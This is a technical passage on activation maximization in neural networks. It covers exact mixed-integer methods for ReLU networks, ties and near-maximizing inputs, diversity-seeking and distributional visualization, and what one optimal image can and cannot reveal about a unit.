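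Other autoencoders avoid the problem by design. In *SALVE*, features are linear and can be negative, so no ReLU sets the feature itself to zero. A search for an input that maximizes one of these features started from noise, passed through vague circular shapes and ended with a golf-ball texture.

### Computing the true maximum

For a small ReLU network, one can replace gradient ascent with an exact method. Fischetti and Jo describe every ReLU unit by linear conditions and one yes/no variable. If a unit receives the vector y from the previous layer, the first conditions are

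w·y + b = u − s, with u ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

Here u is the unit's output and s is how far its pre-activation lies below zero. These conditions alone leave the output undetermined. A pre-activation of 2 could mean u = 2 and s = 0, which is correct, or u = 5 and s = 3. A variable t, which must be 0 or 1, removes the ambiguity:

u ≤ U·t and s ≤ L·(1 − t)

U and L are large enough that the pre-activation always lies between −L and U. If t = 1, the unit is on and s must be zero. If t = 0, the unit is off and u must be zero. The maximizing input is then the solution of a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general solvers exist.

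Such a solver searches through combinations of on and off states. For a whole group of combinations, it computes an upper bound on the activation by letting the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1. If this bound is below the activation of the best image so far, the solver discards the group. When no groups remain, it has proved that no image in the box has a higher activation than the best one found.

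As described earlier, the provably optimal images that Fischetti and Jo printed for their small digit classifier contained no recognizable pattern. Because the images are optimal, the lack of a pattern comes from the units and the allowed set of inputs, although a researcher who got such images from gradient ascent might blame the search.

The solver was more than ten times slower without tight values of U and L. To tighten them, Fischetti and Jo went layer by layer and computed the highest possible u and s for each unit. Computing the highest u is itself activation maximization. They allowed the solver five minutes per bound, and in networks with up to 70 hidden units it reached that limit only a few times.

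### Searching for ties with the same program

This program returns one optimal image for each unit but does not determine whether others tie with it. If the first run finds an image x* at which the unit reaches its highest value M, a second run can check for ties by requiring the unit's value to equal M and maximizing the distance from x*. If the greatest distance is zero, x* is the only maximizing input. Otherwise, the solver returns the tied image farthest from x*.

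The sum of the absolute pixel differences is a convenient measure of distance. Maximizing an absolute value normally needs another yes/no variable, but not for a pixel that is at one of its limits in x*. With pixels between 0 and 1, the difference is xᵢ where x* has a 0 and 1 − xᵢ where it has a 1, and both are linear. Images that maximize a unit over a box often have most of their pixels at the limits, so the second program need not be much larger than the first.

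For the unit max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the box from −1 to 1, the first run might return (1, −1). The second would then return (1, 0), the other end of the line segment of maximizing inputs.

The condition should apply to the pre-activation, u − s, because otherwise all inputs in the box tie when the unit is inactive across it. Solvers work to a small numerical tolerance, so a pixel with an extremely small effect on the unit can appear free to vary even though changing it lowers the unit's value.

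Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no finite set of linear conditions describes them exactly. This method can therefore prove that a maximizing input is unique for a ReLU network, but it can't do so for a sigmoid network.

### The cost of exact maximization

The time needed rises quickly with the number of ReLU units. Fischetti and Jo timed a solver on the related task of finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mistake one digit for another. With 70 hidden units, the solver finished 67% of cases within five minutes. With two larger networks, of 104 and 186 hidden units, it took an hour or more. By comparison, ResNet18 computes about 2.3 million ReLU outputs for one photograph.

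Tractable size has grown slowly partly because the upper bounds are loose. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) its output is 0, but the standard encoding allows an output of 0.25 if t can be 0.5. Such errors accumulate over many units, so the solver can discard fewer groups.

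Anderson and colleagues tightened the encoding with extra inequalities, which the solver adds only as needed. They tested whether changing each pixel of a digit image by at most 0.1 could alter its classification. On a small convolutional network, the average time fell from about 1,230 seconds with the standard encoding to 174. The standard encoding left 79 of 100 cases unproved after half an hour. Activation maximization usually lets each pixel vary over its full range, which makes the bounds even looser.

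The problem gets worse as networks get deeper. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that constants such as U and L grow exponentially with the number of layers.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) addresses a slightly different problem. They trained more than 1,000 networks and removed weights or whole units from them. This made exact optimization between ten and ten thousand times faster, with the largest gains for the most complex networks. Removing units reduces the number of yes/no variables, and pruning also tightens the bounds.

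Pruning can create ties that the original network doesn't have, because it sets weights to zero, and zero weights are a common cause of ties on a box. The pruned network also computes a different function, so its maximizing inputs may not maximize the original unit.

Without such changes, exact methods still fail on networks of modest size. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) embedded 30 copies of a network in a larger optimization problem, a harder task than optimizing one unit of one such network. With three layers of 64 units, neither of the two exact methods tested improved on the starting solution within the time limit. Projected gradient descent, the minimizing version of the algorithm above, closed most of the gap to the best known solution. The paper's own method closed the gap faster, but it is a local search and can't prove its result is optimal.

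Researchers who study large networks therefore rely on local search, usually with restarts. Tong and colleagues compared several versions on ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers and up to 10,000 units per layer. After a series of very small improvements, their own version adds random noise to the best input so far and continues from there.

After two hours, this noisy method generally reached higher values than plain gradient ascent with the same step rule. Tong and colleagues think the plain runs got stuck in local maxima that the noise let their own runs escape. The advantage was smaller in the widest networks, where each step takes longest. All the networks had random, untrained weights, so trained units may behave differently.

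### Five restarts per brain region

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows how much restarts can vary in a large current model. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts brain activity, measured by fMRI, at about 20,000 points on the cortex. It takes its visual input from V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video. Bladon and Bent chose seven visual regions and treated the average prediction over each region as the unit. For each region, they ran 3,000 steps of gradient ascent from five random starts.

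They subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex from this average, because images that excite one region tend to excite many. They also subtracted a small penalty on the image, then maximized the result. Another image could therefore produce a higher prediction for the region itself.

The five images for a region shared a theme but differed in detail. All five images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained different arrangements of features such as eyes, noses or jaw outlines. All five for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, showed sharp streaks. The images' final activations also differed, so the restarts give no evidence that different images tie for the maximum. Even the same random start could lead to different images, because the graphics card's 16-bit arithmetic rounded differently from run to run.

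The image with the highest predicted activation for the face area scored 0.339, compared with 0.080 for the one photograph of a face that Bladon and Bent tested. The image that showed the clearest face had a lower activation. It should be treated with some caution because it was not one of the original five images. Bladon and Bent substituted it for one of them because it was the clearest face their method had ever produced. They recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several restarts instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This makes the pictures easier to interpret, but it also favours images that match what the researcher already expects the region to respond to.

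## How can the full range of strongly activating inputs be found?

A tiny change to a unit can break exact ties between its maximizing inputs, so those ties are a poor guide to what the unit responds to. The near-maximizing set is more stable. It contains every allowed input whose activation is within a stated fraction, such as 5%, of the highest value. If a change to the unit shifts its activation by at most ε at every input, the maximum also shifts by at most ε, so an input that was δ below the old maximum is at most δ + 2ε below the new one.

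The set of strongly activating inputs can be large even if the maximizing input is unique. If an input has the largest allowed norm and lies at an angle θ from the weight vector, a linear unit's weighted sum is cos θ times its highest value. Since cos 18° is about 0.95, every such input within about 18° of the weight vector gives at least 95% of the highest sum. Two of these inputs on opposite sides of the weight vector can be about 36° apart.

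Changing the activation function changes which inputs nearly maximize a unit's activation, even when the maximizing input stays the same. The table shows this for a unit with weights (3, 4) and inputs of norm 1.

| Activation function | Bias | Highest value | Largest angle from the weights at 95% of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 18° |
| ReLU | −2 | 3 | 14° |
| Sigmoid | −2 | 0.953 | 32° |
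| Tanh | −2 | 0.995 | 41° |

Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at high pre-activations, so inputs that match the weights less well still produce activations close to the maximum. In this example, sigmoid and tanh units have more near-maximizing inputs than ReLU units.

### The complex cell

The standard example of a unit with many equally good inputs is the complex cell in the primary visual cortex, which Hubel and Wiesel discovered in cats in the 1960s. A simple cell responds to a striped patch with a particular orientation, stripe width and phase, which is the position of the light and dark stripes within the patch. A complex cell responds to the same orientation and stripe width at any phase.

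The usual model of a complex cell, the energy model, has two striped filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other. It squares their responses, x₁ and x₂, and adds the squares. Suppose the filters have norm 1 and are perpendicular. A matching patch of norm 1 with phase φ then gives x₁ = cos φ and x₂ = sin φ, so the cell's value is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 for every phase. Any other image of norm at most 1 gives a lower value, because its norm is less than 1 or it includes a component that neither filter detects. The maximizing inputs therefore form a circle.

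Four ReLUs can imitate this cell by computing

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂|

Only four inputs on the circle then tie for the maximum of 1.41, at phases of 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Halfway between them, the value is 1.00. With eight ReLUs at evenly spaced phases, eight inputs tie for the maximum, and the lowest value on the circle is 92% of the maximum. With sixteen ReLUs, the lowest value is 98% of the maximum.

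Slightly uneven weights remove even these ties. If max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) each have a weight of 1.05 in the four-ReLU cell, the only maximizing input is at 45°, with a value of 1.485. The other three peaks are still within 5% of that value.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, by Cadena, Weis and colleagues, describes an imperfect complex cell that has a unique maximum, although its response is more than 80% of that maximum at every phase. If activation maximization finds this maximum, it returns one striped patch, as it would for a simple cell, so the two kinds of cell can't be told apart from the image.

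### Following the flattest directions

One way to find other strongly activating inputs is to start at the best one and move in the directions that lower the activation least. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, worked this out for units of the form

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + k·x + c

H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), k is a vector and c is a constant. The method has three steps:

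1. Find the best input x* on the sphere of radius ρ. It generally has the form (λI − H)⁻¹k, where I is the identity matrix. The norm of this vector falls as the number λ rises, so a search over λ alone finds the vector with norm ρ.
2. For each direction d of length 1 perpendicular to x*, compute the curvature along the sphere, dᵀHd − (x*ᵀHx* + k·x*)/ρ². Sort the directions from flattest to steepest, using the eigenvectors of H restricted to directions perpendicular to x*.
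3. Follow each direction around the sphere until the activation falls below 80% of the maximum or the input has moved 90°.

For the energy model with ρ = 1, the curvature is 0 in the direction that changes the phase and −2 in every direction that neither filter detects. A linear unit also has a wide set of near-maximizing inputs, but its curvature is the same in all directions, so no particular change to the image leaves its activation unusually stable.

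Berkes and Wiskott tested the method on units trained on moving, rotating and zooming 16 × 16 patches of natural images. For one unit, a 90° move that shifted the phase of the stripes kept the activation at 99.6% of its maximum, while a move that changed their orientation reduced it to below 80% after 55°.

Even a meaningless unit has a flattest direction, so they also needed a baseline. They generated 50,000 random quadratic functions whose outputs on the training images had the same mean and variance as those of the trained units. By this comparison, 28% of the directions in the 50 units they studied were flatter than chance would explain, including the phase-shift direction in every unit.

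Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the method to other networks by computing the Hessian numerically at the best input. For one trained unit whose best image was a striped patch, the five flattest directions included shifts, rotations and changes of size. Units with random weights sometimes had similar striped best images, so the best image alone would not have separated them from the trained units, but their flattest directions were often messy mixtures.

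The method works poorly for ReLU networks. If the maximizing input lies inside a linear region, the Hessian there is zero, so the curvature along the sphere is the same in every direction, as for a linear unit. In the four-ReLU cell, changing the phase and adding an irrelevant pattern both lower the value from 1.41 to 1.00 over the first 45°. Over the next 45°, the phase change raises the value back to 1.41, while the irrelevant pattern lowers it to 0. The 80% rule stops both moves at 37°, before their effects on the value differ.

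### Starting from different images

A local method also can't reach a separate peak if the activation drops too far on the way there. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) deals with this by sorting images that activate a unit into clusters and running a separate search from an average of images in each cluster. For example, the class score for "grocery store" has to be high both for rows of produce and for a storefront. The searches produced eight different kinds of image for this unit.

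The clusters can only contain kinds of image that are in the dataset. The results can also depend on when the search stops. Suppose a nearly perfect complex cell computes x₁² + 0.95x₂², so its only maximizing inputs are at phases 0° and 180°. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at 80° reaches 68° after 100 steps and is within 0.1° of 0° after 1,000. Short runs from many starts would end at many different phases and long runs would end near only two, even though every phase gives at least 95% of the maximum.

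Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, examined whether strongly activating images form one connected region. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For each unit, they searched for images that produced a fixed activation but looked as different as possible from one of the unit's most strongly activating images. Some searches started from that image and others from random points.

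In every layer, the searches from random points ended farther away. Wang and Ponce conclude that the images at a given activation generally form separate regions, and that no ridge of high activation connects the peaks. Their conclusion assumes that a search from the best image can reach everything connected to it, because a search that got stuck would produce the same result.

Units in the middle layers had some very flat directions and some very steep ones, and their peaks were closer to being connected. Near the output, the peaks were more isolated and nearly round, since the farthest image at a given activation was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest. Following flat directions is therefore better suited to the middle layers, and starting from separate points is better suited to the later ones.

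### Optimizing several images together

Cadena and colleagues searched for a whole batch of images at once. They maximized the sum of three terms:

- the unit's activation on each image, added up over the batch
- a small reward for images that a generative model of natural images considers likely
- λ times the distance between the two most similar images in the batch

The images start as white noise and have the same fixed norm. A larger λ makes them differ more from one another but eventually lowers their activations. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for their model of a complex cell, or above 90% for trained networks.

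They used the smallest distance because a high average distance doesn't guarantee that the images cover the whole range. Suppose that, of six images of a complex cell's patch, three have a phase of 0° and three have a phase of 180°. The average difference in phase between two images is 108°, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. But the smallest difference is 0° for the images with two phases and 60° for the evenly spaced ones.

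Without the distance term, four of the six images for the imperfect complex cell converged to its single best phase. With λ = 2, the six phases were evenly spread. With larger values of λ, some images no longer activated the cell strongly.

Cadena and colleagues then studied VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16. In one of its early layers, the distance term made the smallest distance between images 2 to 100 times larger, while the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. The largest increases may partly reflect how similar the images were without the term. A network with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variety, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

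The units ranged between two extremes. At one, they responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. At the other, they responded to a shape in a fixed place, such as a circular outline, even when its size and colour changed slightly. Averaging two of the images for a shape unit usually gave another strongly activating image, but averaging two for a texture unit blurred the pattern and lowered the activation.

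ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had learned to classify the same photographs about equally well, but the early layers of ResNet-50 gave less varied images, and almost none of their units responded to a texture regardless of its position. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why VGG's features work better for generating textures and transferring artistic styles.

### Learning a continuous family of images

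A batch of six images includes only some of the inputs that strongly activate a unit, and blending those images doesn't always produce the others. For example, the midpoint between two striped patches with opposite phases is uniform grey, to which a complex cell doesn't respond at all. Moving around the circle, by gradually shifting the phase of the stripes, keeps the activation high.

Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, trained a small network to draw this path. The network takes a pixel's position and a number t and outputs that pixel's brightness, so each value of t gives a complete image. Training rewards images that strongly activate the chosen unit. It also rewards images for being similar when their values of t are close and different when those values are far apart.

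For a simulated complex cell, t was an angle, so its highest and lowest values gave the same image. The network then reproduced the circle of phases almost perfectly. For a simulated simple cell, which has only one best image, the network learned to produce the same image whatever the extra inputs were.

The researcher has to choose the number of extra inputs and whether the ends of each input's range join up. When Baroni and colleagues used a line instead of a circle for the complex cell, training pushed the images at the two ends apart, so the network could leave out part of the circle. With one extra input and a unit that ignored both phase and orientation, the network found only part of the two-dimensional set.

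They also applied the method to a network that predicts the responses of 458 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex. For selected neurons, the method found families of images that differed almost only in phase.

*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) uses these families to compare neurons. Its method learns a family of images for one neuron, then moves, rotates and stretches it to activate another neuron as strongly as possible. The result can depend on which neuron the family was learned for. A simple cell's best patch also activates a matching complex cell, but most of the complex cell's patches do not activate the simple cell. Among the macaque neurons, the method recovered groups of simple and complex cells as well as other groups.

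### When the images differ for the wrong reasons

Rewarding differences between inputs can produce variety even for a linear unit. At 90% of the highest weighted sum, an input can be about 26° from the weight vector. If the input has at least six pixels, six such inputs can all be 39° from one another. These inputs differ only in patterns that the unit ignores, so the differences provide no specific information about it. Comparisons with random weights or random functions, such as those of Cadena and colleagues and of Berkes and Wiskott, are therefore important. Olah and colleagues also warned that pushing images to differ can introduce unnecessary artifacts, such as eyes.

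The measure of difference also affects what the search finds. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that kept a class score close to its value on a reference image while differing from that image as much as possible in a chosen layer. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. The table shows the main differences they found in an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

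| Where they measured the difference | How the images mainly differed |
|---|---|
| Pixels | brightness and contrast |
| A middle layer | texture and colour |
| A late layer | viewpoint or number of objects |

A researcher who measured only pixel differences between inputs could conclude that the class score depends little on brightness. Measuring differences in a late layer's activations instead could suggest that the same score depends little on viewpoint. Both conclusions can be true without describing the full set of strongly activating inputs.

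Activations in the pixel experiment were on average 34% below those of the reference images, so most of these images would fail the 90% threshold that Cadena and colleagues used. However, ordinary rotations, shifts and changes of size, at their most extreme, lowered the activation more while changing the pixels less.

Tausani and colleagues also showed the images to 25 people, who recognized the best images of the adversarially trained network about as well as natural photographs. They did worse on the varied images, especially those that differed in a late layer. Testing only the best images would have overstated the network's similarity to human vision.

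### How a regularizer chooses among the candidates

When a search maximizes the activation minus a penalty λR(x), even a tiny penalty can determine which of many tied inputs it returns. In the earlier plateau example, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 0.5), all points of the unit disc with x₁ ≥ 0.5 tie for the maximum. If we subtract λ‖x‖², the only maximizing input is (0.5, 0), the plateau point with the smallest norm, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.000001.

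The resulting image wrongly suggests that the unit responds to a moderate x₁ together with an x₂ of zero, when x₂ has no effect on the unit and any larger x₁ in the disc would activate it just as strongly. With a penalty on the difference between the two pixels, λ|x₁ − x₂|, and a small λ, the maximizing inputs are the points on the line from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.71, 0.71), which suggest that the unit responds to both pixels equally.

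In general, suppose s is any input that maximizes the activation and y is an input that maximizes the activation minus the penalty. The activation at y is no higher than at s, but the activation minus the penalty is at least as high, so the penalty at y is no larger than at s. If y is one of several inputs that tie for the highest activation, it has the smallest penalty among them.

Penalties also affect which of several inputs with nearly equal activations is found. For the cell x₁² + 0.95x₂², subtracting a penalty of 0.1x₁², which never exceeds a tenth of the cell's maximum, moves the maximizing inputs from phases 0° and 180° to phases 90° and 270°. A weak penalty can determine more of the resulting image when the set of near-maximizing inputs is wider.

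### Replacing the best image with a distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) interprets the penalty as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the activation and λR(x) is the penalty, gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a crude model of natural images, so the visualization reflects properties of both this model and the unit.

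The most probable image can also be unlike typical ones. If 784 pixels are independent standard normal variables, the most probable image has every pixel at zero, but almost every sample has a norm close to 28.

Zhou and colleagues therefore propose describing a unit with a distribution of images instead of one best image. Let p be the distribution of natural images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

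minimize KL(q ‖ p) subject to an average of a(x) under q of at least m

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

The number β is zero if natural images already reach the level m on average, and grows as m rises. Each natural image keeps some probability, but strongly activating images gain the most. Keeping only natural images above a fixed activation instead tends to select images just above the cutoff, and a small change to the cutoff can change many of the selected images.

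Inputs that nearly tie for the maximum still appear in samples from such a distribution. For example, if p gives every phase of the cell x₁² + 0.95x₂² the same probability and β = 10, the best phase is only 1.65 times as likely as the worst under q. If p is uniform on the disc in the plateau example, q spreads evenly over the whole plateau as β grows, whereas the norm penalty selected a single point.

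Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image and adjusts the current one to increase the chosen feature's activation. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, which a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the vision model DINOv3.

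They compared it with MACO, a form of activation maximization, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt that makes an image generator activate the feature. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Four people also rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced the set.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1 to 4) |
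|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS produced clearer images at a similar activation. The quality scores favour a method designed to produce natural-looking images, so the human ratings are better evidence. None of these measures shows whether the samples cover every kind of input that activates a feature, and four images could easily miss a rare one.

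EnergyDPS also takes more time and memory than ordinary activation maximization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural inputs that matter to the model. If a feature responded equally strongly to photographs of wings and to a noise-like pattern, nearly all the samples would show wings.

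## What can one maximizing image tell us about a unit?

Researchers often conclude that a unit detects what its maximizing image shows. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of this reasoning. Erhan and colleagues thought that a maximizing pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Olah and colleagues made the stronger claim that optimization "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

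If the search succeeded, the image is one input that produces the unit's highest activation. To conclude from it what the unit detects, we also need to know that the details in the image affect the activation and that no very different image activates the unit almost as strongly. Ties for the maximum cast doubt on whether the details matter, and a very different image can come close to the maximum even when the maximizing image is unique.

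### Details that vary across ties

In the earlier plateau example, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 0.5) on the unit disc, one search might return (0.6, 0.8) and another (0.6, −0.8). A researcher who saw only the first result could conclude that the unit responds to a high x₂. The second result refutes this, because x₂ has the opposite sign and the activation is the same. An input in the disc maximizes the unit exactly when x₁ ≥ 0.5, regardless of x₂.

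This suggests that we should attribute to a unit only what all its strongly activating inputs share. We use strongly activating inputs rather than exactly tied ones because such ties are easily broken. A complex cell's strongly activating inputs share the orientation and width of their stripes, but not their phase.

A detail that varies across tied inputs is irrelevant only within the range where it varies. In the earlier box example, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), the tied inputs have x₂ between −1 and 0. If x₁ = 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the unit's value from 1 to 0.

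Conversely, a detail shared by inputs that strongly activate a unit may come from the allowed set. Suppose a linear unit outputs x₁. On the unit disc, every input that gives at least 95% of the maximum output has x₂ between −0.31 and 0.31, because a large x₁ forces x₂ to be small. On the box, x₂ can still take any allowed value. Photographs can mislead in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training images always show cows on grass. Every cow photograph activates the unit, and a realistic visualization might also include cows.

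The rule is least useful when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a unit computes max(y₁, y₂), where y₁ measures how much an image looks like a cat's face and y₂ how much it looks like the front of a car. Some images that maximize the unit show only a cat's face and others show only the front of a car, so they don't all share either feature. Under the rule, we can then attribute nothing to the unit, although a short list of patterns would describe it well. Researchers call such units, which are common in neural networks, polysemantic.

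It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic, because images that look very different can belong to a single concept. For example, images of produce and storefronts both activate the "grocery store" score, though they look about as different as cats and cars.

### A unique maximizing image can still mislead

On the interval from −1 to 1, the functions x and |x| + 0.1x are each maximized only at x = 1. At x = −1, the first function has its lowest value, −1, while the second reaches 0.9, which is 82% of its maximum of 1.1. Since both functions have the same maximizing input, we can't tell from that input alone that the second responds almost as strongly to the opposite input.

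A second-layer unit can compute either function from the same two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Weights of 1 and −1 give the first function, and weights of 1.1 and 0.9 give the second.

This can also happen with sigmoid units. The earlier unit 1.01σ(x₁ − 4) + σ(x₂ − 4) has a unique maximizing input, but an input with almost exactly the reverse pattern gives 99% of the maximum. Uniqueness rules out an exact tie, but a researcher who wants to know what a unit detects also needs to know about near ties.

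### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues prove a more general result about how well a researcher can predict a unit's value on a new input. They assume that the researcher knows the unit's exact maximizing and minimizing inputs and its value at both, which is more than a real search provides. Any input with every pixel between 0 and 1 is allowed, and the unit's value also lies between 0 and 1.

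Without understanding the unit, a researcher can always guess the midpoint between its highest and lowest values, and the error will never be more than half the unit's range. The theorem shows that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the researcher knows that the unit is piecewise linear or that it never decreases when any pixel increases.

The proof constructs two functions that give the researcher the same information. For a single input x between 0 and 1, one such pair is:

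- max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1
- min(1, 2x), which rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't tell whether the value there is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The second function has ties at its maximum, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both strictly increase on this interval, so each has its only maximum at 1 and its only minimum at 0. At x = 0.5, their values are about 0.001 and 0.999, so any single prediction for x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them.

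If the researcher knows that the unit is convex, the guaranteed lower bound on the error falls to a quarter of the range. Linear units can still be ambiguous on a box with two or more pixels. A variant of the example in Geirhos and colleagues shows this without ties:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 | 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the only maximizing input | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the only minimizing input | 0 | 0 |
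| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first unit responds when x₁ is present, and the second responds when x₂ is absent. The maximizing input has x₁ and lacks x₂, so it doesn't show which of the two a unit responds to.

On a ball, the same information determines a linear unit completely. The maximizing input gives the direction of the weights. Half the difference between the highest and lowest pre-activations is ρ‖w‖, and their average is the bias. If the unit ends in a sigmoid, inverting it recovers both pre-activations from the outputs. With ReLU, the lower one can't be recovered if it is negative. The invertibility that Paria and colleagues emphasize therefore helps here, but only for a unit whose pre-activation is linear in the pixels.

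The theorem describes the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that differ so much despite having the same extremes. They report preliminary evidence that more linear units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, they measured how much the gradient changed direction at the start of a search. People had interpreted units with smaller changes more successfully, with a rank correlation of −0.36. However, a measure based on how far the whole search path deviated from a straight line showed no significant correlation.

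### What a maximizing image hides about inhibition

Suppose y₁ measures how strongly an image shows a yellow, curved shape and y₂ measures how strongly it shows a duck's head, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit that computes max(0, y₁) responds to both bananas and yellow duck bills, while one that computes max(0, y₁ − y₂) can separate the two. The input (y₁, y₂) = (1, 0) maximizes both units, so a picture of a banana doesn't show whether ducks inhibit the unit or have no effect on it.

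Minimizing the second unit's pre-activation gives (0, 1), a duck's head with no yellow shape. This identifies the feature with the negative weight, but the unit would output zero on this image even without that weight. The weight changes the output only when y₁ is also positive. At (1, 1), it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) use bananas and duck bills to introduce this problem in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They argue for studying "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time.

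To find tense images, they choose an earlier layer and multiply each of its outputs by the rate at which the chosen unit's pre-activation changes with that output. Positive products measure excitation, and negative ones measure inhibition. In the duck example, the products are 1 and −1 at (1, 1) but 0 and −1 at (0, 1), so only the first image, which has both excitation and inhibition, is tense.

In a deep network, the products need not add up to the pre-activation. Hamblin and colleagues found that the sum closely tracked class scores when they used most of the intermediate layers of several image classifiers. The match was much weaker when they used pixels or when the calculation passed through batch normalization layers, which rescale activations.

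When the method was applied to an Inception-V1 unit that responds to curves, the images that excited the unit most contained curves in one orientation, and those that inhibited it most contained curves in the opposite orientation. Some tense images contained both kinds of curve in different places. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, and it was harder to see what caused either.

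Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether people can infer what inhibits a unit from images that excite it. They showed 48 people six strongly exciting images for each feature, then asked them to pick another exciting image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. People recognized exciting images well in all three layers tested, but they were significantly better at finding inhibiting images in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. This fits the result for a first-layer unit with inputs restricted to a ball, where the minimizing input is the negative of the maximizing input.

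Their method has a serious limitation in deeper layers. A network can represent more features than a layer has units if features share units, which researchers call superposition. A feature unrelated to the chosen unit can then contribute excitation and inhibition that cancel out. In the deeper layers of Inception-V1, the same photographs produced large contributions for many different units. Hamblin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of superposition, so we may learn little from a tense image there about what the chosen unit distinguishes.

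### Optimized images and photographs

Most researchers care more about how a network processes photographs than about how it processes every possible input. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested whether Inception-V1 processes a feature visualization for a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They used class scores because it is clear what these are supposed to detect, which is not true of most units.

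They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each, because comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. At each layer, they ranked the units by activation for each image and measured how similar the rankings were between pairs of images. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the average for photographs of different classes.

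In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a cat photograph's activations were about as different from a cat visualization's as from a pizza photograph's. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the difference arises because the visualizations look unlike anything in the training data. They used photographs of objects from outside the network's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar object still produced more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph of the same familiar class. Unfamiliar objects alone therefore do not explain the difference, although the visualizations may be much more unusual than these photographs.

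The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that an image can produce a high class score through intermediate activations very unlike those of ordinary photographs from that class. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network, one visualization method and one layer of units.

The gap is largest for silent units, which output zero on every image in a dataset but may activate on other inputs. In the unit disc, the earlier ReLU unit with weights (3, 4) and bias −4.9 can activate only on inputs within about 11.5° of its weight vector. If a dataset contains no such input, the unit is silent on that dataset but still has a unique maximizing input. A picture of this input correctly shows what would activate the unit, but removing the unit would not change the network's output on any image in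 the dataset.

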